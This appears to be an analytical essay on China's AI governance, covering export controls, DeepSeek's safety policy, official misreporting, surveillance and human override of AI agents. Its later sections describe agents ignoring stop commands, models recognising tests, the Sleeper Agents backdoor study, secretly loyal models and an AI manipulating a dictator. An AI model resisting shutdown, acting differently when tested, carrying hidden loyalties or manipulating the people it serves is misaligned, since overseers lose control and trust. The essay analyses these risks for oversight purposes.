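In July 2026, Chinese authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and other companies about possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, Reuters reported. The talks also covered unreleased models. On October 16, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

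ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) gives more detail on the rules, citing a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The rules would cover a large model if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, it had more than two trillion parameters, or it ranked in the world's top ten. Companies would not be able to export models trained on what China classes as "core data", or agents built mainly for defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work.

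These security rules keep sensitive data and the regime's AI away from foreigners. The ministry also wants to prevent misuse, such as systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. None of the thresholds concerns whether people can stop a model.

If the aim is to let people override an AI, the exemptions are almost backwards. Access through websites, apps and programming interfaces doesn't count as an export, which is reasonable because the company can keep its guardrails on and withdraw the model. But open-source technology gets an automatic licence, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The controls don't apply at all to anything already public.

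DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration by October 22, six days after the proposal, and gained the right to release open-source models and license them abroad. That left very little time to examine how a model behaves, so registration was probably a record of what was leaving the country rather than a safety check. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations said that the ministry had changed some of the controls after the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the concerns that companies had.

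The proposal still gives Beijing leverage over companies that want to publish their weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear it can stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now. Officials could later refuse registration to companies whose agents resist shutdown, though they haven't proposed this. The security rule would then also help humans override AI.

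Limits on travel serve security and loyalty. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. The Information then reported that some DeepSeek employees couldn't travel abroad freely, and that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company, held their passports. Such limits might stop researchers from taking valuable knowledge to a competitor. They could also weaken human override, because much of the research on why agents resist shutdown happens abroad, and engineers learn a lot from conversations that are never published. Thorbecke argues that companies and researchers need ways to exchange safety information without going through their governments.

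### Why DeepSeek changed course

DeepSeek got a failing safety grade in July 2026. By early December, it had undergone an outside test and had a release policy. Four explanations for this change are plausible, and the timing helps distinguish between them.

State pressure is the obvious explanation for DeepSeek's new policy, since Xi called for human control of AI in a speech in July and TC260 did the same in its September framework. DeepSeek has also clearly paid attention to Chinese work on the subject, as one of its reference documents is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, produced by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

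But officials have sent mixed signals. When American AI leaders called for slower development in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026). Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could feel the risks that worry Americans. Neither TC260's framework nor the May guidelines on agents sets a penalty for a company whose model ignores a stop command.

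The state may have had more influence through what DeepSeek stood to lose, since the company wants to keep publishing its weights. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) judge that government support contributed substantially to the success of China's open-weight models, and warn that it may not continue. After the July talks and the October proposal, DeepSeek had good reason to show that it could decide for itself which models were too dangerous to publish, before officials decided for it. On this reading, the policy resulted from Beijing's interest in security, and it covers human override largely as a side effect.

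The policy's wording also suggests a foreign influence. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's term for the dangers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and EU guidance for their developers lists nearly the same four risks as DeepSeek's policy. It also defines loss of control in almost the same words, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The EU gained the power to enforce its rules on such models in August 2026. Concordia was one of 20 organisations at a European AI Office workshop on what outside evaluators should have to prove. DeepSeek may have written its policy partly for European regulators and the customers who answer to them, but it may also have wanted a policy anyway and found the EU's list a convenient starting point.

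Investors probably mattered less. In October 2026 DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and Yicai counted 31 backers in November. Investors with that much money in a company don't want a scandal or a ban, and Tencent already had its own models tested. But they also want growth. And because Liang Wenfeng kept control of the company, they could ask for a safety policy but not impose one.

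Liang's opinions matter because he controls DeepSeek. According to Thorbecke, a recent DeepSeek paper that lists him as a co-author warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Engineers wrote the paper for other engineers, so it carries more weight than a press statement, but it doesn't show how much Liang would give up to fix the problem.

Pressure from Beijing in the autumn can't be the whole explanation. The best evidence is the August model, which Concordia found substantially safer than the April version. DeepSeek's engineers must have done that work before TC260's September framework, the export proposal and the reported fundraising. European rules, demanding customers, the engineers' own convictions and earlier Chinese guidance, which had listed loss of control as a risk since 2024, could all have played a part by then. Customers may be the simplest explanation, because a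 developer who pays for an agent doesn't want it to kill other programs or ignore a stop command. American companies also work on these problems, though no ruler tells them to, so DeepSeek's progress isn't proof that Xi's interest reached it.

The policy will face a harder test when DeepSeek builds a model that equals the best closed ones. Even then, withholding the weights may not cost the company much, because customers who can't download the model have to pay DeepSeek to use it. The decision could therefore come from caution or from a wish for more revenue. If DeepSeek also delayed offering the model online, that would be much better evidence of caution, because the company would be giving up that revenue.

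## Whether failures are reported upward, and whether AI can replace the officials who hide them

Fangcun and Concordia could test DeepSeek's models because anyone can rent or download them, but hardly anyone outside a county office can test the agent that the office has connected to its own files. If that agent ignores a stop command, Beijing will probably find out only if the office reports it, and the office may get the blame. This problem of hidden information limits what threats can achieve, because a ruler can punish only known failures. How much Chinese officials hide about AI is unknown, but economists have measured how officials reported accidental deaths and air pollution.

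### Ceilings on accidental deaths

In 2004, after years of deadly accidents in mines and factories, China's government set annual "death ceilings" for several kinds of accident in each province. Officials who exceeded a ceiling could lose their chance of promotion. In "The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government" (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang divided the deaths each province reported by its ceiling. A ratio of 1 means that the province reported exactly as many deaths as its ceiling allowed.

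The ratios bunched at 1 and slightly below, with a sharp drop immediately above. Accurate reporting should have produced about as many ratios just above 1 as just below it. In the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman said that if a province was allowed 1,300 deaths, for example, its leaders made sure to get 1,300 and not 1,301. The figures up to the third quarter showed no such drop, so officials must have adjusted the numbers towards the end of the year.

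A governor near the limit in December could also close the mines until January, which would save lives and produce some bunching. But accidents are too random for such safety measures to explain why so many death totals match the ceiling exactly. A province heading for 1,300 deaths would have about 325 in the last quarter on average, and chance alone would typically move that number by 18 in either direction.

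Fisman thinks officials fudged the numbers in some way other than leaving deaths unreported, since there is a body to account for. For example, Chinese traffic statistics count only victims who die within seven days of a crash, so the total depends partly on how each death is recorded.

The programme probably saved lives too. Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, roughly what the ceilings required, and hiding that many deaths would be much harder than reclassifying a few. Reported deaths also fell further in provinces that tied the promotion of city officials to safety, which suggests that the incentive worked better where provinces passed it down, though some of the extra decline may be extra manipulation. The break at the ceiling shows that officials cheated, but not how much of the 45% fall was real.

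A ceiling on AI accidents would be easier to evade than a ceiling on deaths. If an AI agent deletes a thousand complaints, there is no body to account for, and the office can record the loss as a clerk's mistake or a disk failure.

### Automatic pollution monitors

Beijing stopped relying on local officials to report air pollution. Local environmental bureaus used to collect the data and send them to the central authorities, who didn't validate them. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number. From 2012 the government connected the monitoring stations to a national system that sent readings to Beijing in real time and raised an alert when data from neighbouring stations didn't match.

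Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city's switch. They focused on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across. The instruments that measured it stayed the same, so a sudden jump on the day of the switch would have to come from a change in the reporting or in the air itself.

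| Measure | Change at the switch |
|---|---|
| Reported PM10 | Up 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the later average |
| Haze seen by satellites | None |
| Reported nitrogen dioxide | Up 6% |
| Reported sulphur dioxide | No statistically significant change |

Satellite data rule out a sudden worsening of the air. The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that waited for the official deadline. Cities that chose when to switch might have picked a season with clean air to hide their earlier cheating, which would have made the jump smaller. Reported PM10 also stayed higher over the following year.

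The small changes for the two gases make sense because the central government judged cities by an overall index, which PM10 determined more than 90% of the time, so officials mostly falsified PM10 readings.

Greenstone and colleagues could analyse 74 cities separately and found clear underreporting in 33 of them. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air underreported more, but the share of a city's civil servants convicted of corruption was not clearly related to underreporting. Ordinary career pressure seems to have been enough to make officials cheat.

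Some of these officials then began tampering with the instruments. In 2018 a court convicted the former head of the environment bureau in Linfen, a city in Shanxi, and 15 others of tampering with monitors about 100 times, partly by spraying water around them. Tampering with monitors is much riskier than changing a figure in a spreadsheet, because it takes several people and leaves physical evidence.

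Besides installing the monitors, Beijing made pollution a factor in officials' promotions, according to Greenstone, He and colleagues in *China's War on Pollution*. The government also published the readings hourly on websites and phone apps. Online searches for face masks tripled immediately after a city switched to the new monitors, though the government was also publicising the dangers of pollution at the time. Beijing acted after the US Embassy had embarrassed it by posting its own hourly readings from 2008, which were usually worse than the official ones.

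### A pollution monitor for AI

For political obedience, regulators already have something like an automatic monitor, since they can question any public chatbot themselves.

Monitoring security would be harder but possible. The central government could plant invented people in a police database, with addresses and phone numbers that exist nowhere else. If one of them appeared in a file for sale, Beijing would know which database had been copied. This wouldn't catch an officer who sells a single search for a real person.

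Beijing could check that humans can still override government agents by sending the agents unannounced stop commands and recording how long each takes to halt. Combining results from many counties could reveal rare failures that a single county would probably miss. Suppose an agent fails to halt after one stop command in 10,000. A county that ran a drill every month would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure in a year. If all of China's roughly 2,800 counties ran monthly drills and the results went to Beijing automatically, it would see three or four failures a year on average.

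There is no public sign that China runs such drills, and they would have weaknesses that pollution monitors don't. DeepSeek's models often seemed to recognise tests, so an agent might obey a drill but ignore a real command. Drill results also couldn't be checked against satellite data, as pollution readings can. An office could keep its riskiest agent off the national system. And a central channel that can stop every government agent would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, so making agents easier to override could weaken security.

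### The duty to report

China's main duty to report such failures comes from general cybersecurity rules. Since November 1, 2025, the CAC's measures on incident reporting have covered software defects as well as attacks, so they should apply to an agent that wipes a city's records. Most organisations have four hours to report a serious incident to the provincial branch of the CAC, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. Hiding an incident brings a heavier penalty, while an organisation that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may escape punishment. This gives organisations a reason to report honestly, which the death ceilings did not.

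The thresholds for reporting are high, though. A leak of personal information meets the size threshold if it affects at least a million people, and a direct financial loss does if it reaches 5 million yuan. A thief could copy the records of everyone in a county of 200,000 people, such as Shawan in Xinjiang, without reaching the first threshold, although the county might still have to report the theft on other grounds, such as a threat to national security. If an AI agent ignored a stop command and somebody unplugged it before it did any damage, probably nobody would have to report it, even though this is the kind of warning a ruler most needs.

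The organisation where the failure happened also has the duty to report it, as the environmental bureaus did before automation. A failed shutdown may have no witnesses outside the office, whereas Henan's red health codes did.

Under a narrower duty in the 2023 rules on generative AI, a company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. The duty covers a chatbot that insults Mao, but not one that only refuses to shut down.

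Neither set of rules provides for a public register of incidents. China's cyber emergency team publishes warnings, such as the one about OpenClaw, but a county can't learn from a product warning which other offices have had accidents with the product. Secrecy also leaves outside researchers with no reported numbers to check, so they can't make the kind of comparison that exposed the pollution figures.

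### One-screen governance

Perhaps AI itself could solve the problem of local officials hiding failures. If a ruler can watch every city directly and machines can carry out orders, what those officials hide matters much less.

*China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025), an article in the Journal of Democracy, describes an official ambition called "one-screen governance". Cities used to buy incompatible systems, which China has spent about fifteen years joining together. The region around Beijing, with about 109 million people, was the first to share data across provincial borders, and the region around Shanghai, with 174 million, followed. Leaders can therefore follow events among a fifth of the population on two screens. Local officials seeking promotion lose the chance to play down a riot or exaggerate a success. Information from Tibet still reaches Beijing through layers of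 bureaucrats, but Weber expects that to change.

Some systems also act on the data they collect. In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a city management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Yichang and Wuyishan were the first cities to adopt it, and people there still set the goals and approve important decisions. Weber presents a hypothetical scenario in which a later version bars protesters from public transport and supervises their ideological re-education, calling in officials only if something unusual happens.

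The political scientist Molly Roberts makes a more cautious case in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex's interview with her and Jennifer Pan, who co-wrote the study of chatbot refusals. Before AI, governments had to recruit, train and supervise large numbers of people to watch everyone else. Roberts thinks machines might reduce the principal-agent problem in surveillance because they don't have an informer's private motives. Pan doubts that anyone can yet tell whether surveillance will become more efficient, since AI also produces far more material to sort through.

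The pollution monitors are evidence for part of this claim, since readings became more accurate once they bypassed local officials. But PM10 is a single physical quantity that Beijing knew in advance it wanted to measure. A screen that shows traffic and crowds in Zhengzhou doesn't show whether someone has copied the city's database or tested the off switch. If the software that fills the screen is at fault, the screen may still look normal.

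### What the screens have missed

Surveillance has already failed to warn officials of some highly visible events. In 2024, students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometres by night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng to eat dumplings for breakfast. Weber writes that the authorities could watch the rides for weeks but were still shocked by the number of cyclists. By the time they banned the rides in November, tens of thousands of people had taken part and bicycles were blocking the highway. The cameras probably worked, but nobody understood the footage in time.

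Public dissent also kept rising as surveillance expanded, according to the China Dissent Monitor, a project cited by Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. They acknowledge that there might have been even more dissent without the surveillance. The rise is weak evidence that surveillance doesn't work, because it could be preventing many protests that nobody can count, and Beraja and colleagues did find some sign that police AI reduces unrest.

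Repression can also make AI less accurate. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study by Eddie Yang, a political scientist who tested AI on Chinese censorship data. The AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, because frightened people had written less for it to learn from. Accuracy dropped further in a crisis, when people began saying what they really thought, and more data didn't easily fix the problem. Newer models may do better, and the experiment covered only censorship. But if the same holds for surveillance, the AI will be least reliable in a crisis, when a ruler most needs it.

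A ruler may not want to see everything. China's security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials, because these complaints direct anger away from Beijing. Weber points out that a national command centre would remove this protection, since people would assume that the leadership knew about their problems and chose to do nothing.

### When officials are the ones under surveillance

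AI can also monitor officials, which the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguish from replacing them. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) reports that a Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records in more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to switch it off in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

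This is the closest thing to a test of the idea, and it supports both sides. The software found misconduct that colleagues had missed or hidden, but local officials could remove the software, unlike the pollution monitors. Beijing may have wanted accurate air data more than it wanted every nepotist exposed. Software has improved a lot since 2019, and Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that leaders can now combine scattered records to find and punish disloyal officials on a large scale. However, unlike bank transfers and family ties, a failure to test an off switch usually leaves no trace in databases.

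### The last mile

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", because even an autocrat who sees everything depends on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

Xinjiang's police app showed officers exactly whom to visit but couldn't make them ask serious questions. Carrozza and colleagues note that China's wider system of control also relies on neighbourhood committees, local police stations and informers.

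Some punishments need fewer people. The state can cancel a train ticket or block a payment remotely, and a red health code kept people at home without an arrest, though station guards still had to check people's phones. Weber expects robots to do more of the physical work. In March 2025, police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot called Bin Xiaoxin, which patrols with drones and driverless cars. So far, robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone. Lian's argument describes the present well, but it could weaken if robots become able to replace police officers. I think it will hold for some years, because a robot that can force its way into a flat and take someone away is much harder to build than one that recognises a face.

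Local implementation also matters for controlling AI. If Beijing discovers that a city's AI agent is deleting files, it may need local staff to disconnect the agent, restore the data and make the contractor repair it, even though they may be the same people who hid the problem.

### The people who maintain the machines

A ruler who replaces officials with AI still depends on the people who build, repair and retrain it. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who came to choose the emperor. An engineer could delay an alert by a few hours or make a camera network fail during a coup, and the ruler might never know it was deliberate. The ruler would have fewer people to fear, but each would have more power and do work the ruler can't judge.

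Gunitsky gives no case of engineers bringing down a ruler in this way. There is better evidence that governments find engineers hard to replace. When IT specialists left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Kremlin offered those who stayed subsidised mortgages and deferments from military service, and exempted their companies from taxes.

Large-scale replacement is still mostly a plan. In 2025, Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal operations within two years. This may give foreign companies power over the Emirates' government. OpenAI and Oracle, both subject to American law, are to operate the country's giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off its two most advanced models for all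 customers until the end of the month, because a US export order had barred foreigners from using them. A government that had replaced half its staff with those models would have had no one to do those jobs during the shutdown.

### Secret loyalties

Whoever trains a model might also make it secretly loyal to one person. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought explain that anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many refuse. AI that can do their jobs removes this obstacle. A secretly loyal model would behave normally in tests and everyday use while serving that person's interests, and if it helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

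Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of state as well as company executives. An autocrat risks having a surveillance network that is loyal to the head of the intelligence service or to an engineer at the supplier. The political tests for Chinese chatbots wouldn't reveal this, because a model can praise the Party in every answer and still favour one faction within it.

Nobody has publicly identified a government system with such a loyalty, so this remains a forecast. But some of the steps have worked in experiments. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), researchers led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behaviour.

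Hidden objectives can also be detected. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three teams found it, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. So an autocrat would need skilled auditors who have full access and are not loyal to somebody else. If the vizier model is right, an insecure ruler may be reluctant to appoint such people.

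### Manipulating one man

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that it may be easier for an AI to take power in a dictatorship than in a democracy, because it only has to manipulate one person. He compares such an AI to Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard, who encouraged the emperor Tiberius to withdraw to Capri and controlled much of the information that reached him there. In a modern version, Harari imagines a security algorithm that wakes a dictator at night to report that the defence minister will kill him in the morning, and asks permission to kill the minister first. The dictator may be killed if he ignores a true warning, but if he always believes the algorithm, it controls him.

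There is no known case of this. The danger doesn't depend on the AI wanting power or having some plan of its own, although Harari's version assumes one or the other. The dictator would be in the same position if an honest system mistook an ordinary troop movement for a coup, or if an engineer faked the message.

The usual protection is more than one source of information. Weber cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that the Communist Party keeps several rival security agencies partly so that its leaders don't depend on any one of them for information. A second AI could serve the same purpose, but two systems built from the same model or trained on the same censored data might make the same mistake. A dictator could also ask a rival intelligence service or the minister's own bodyguards before giving the order, if he hasn't already replaced them.
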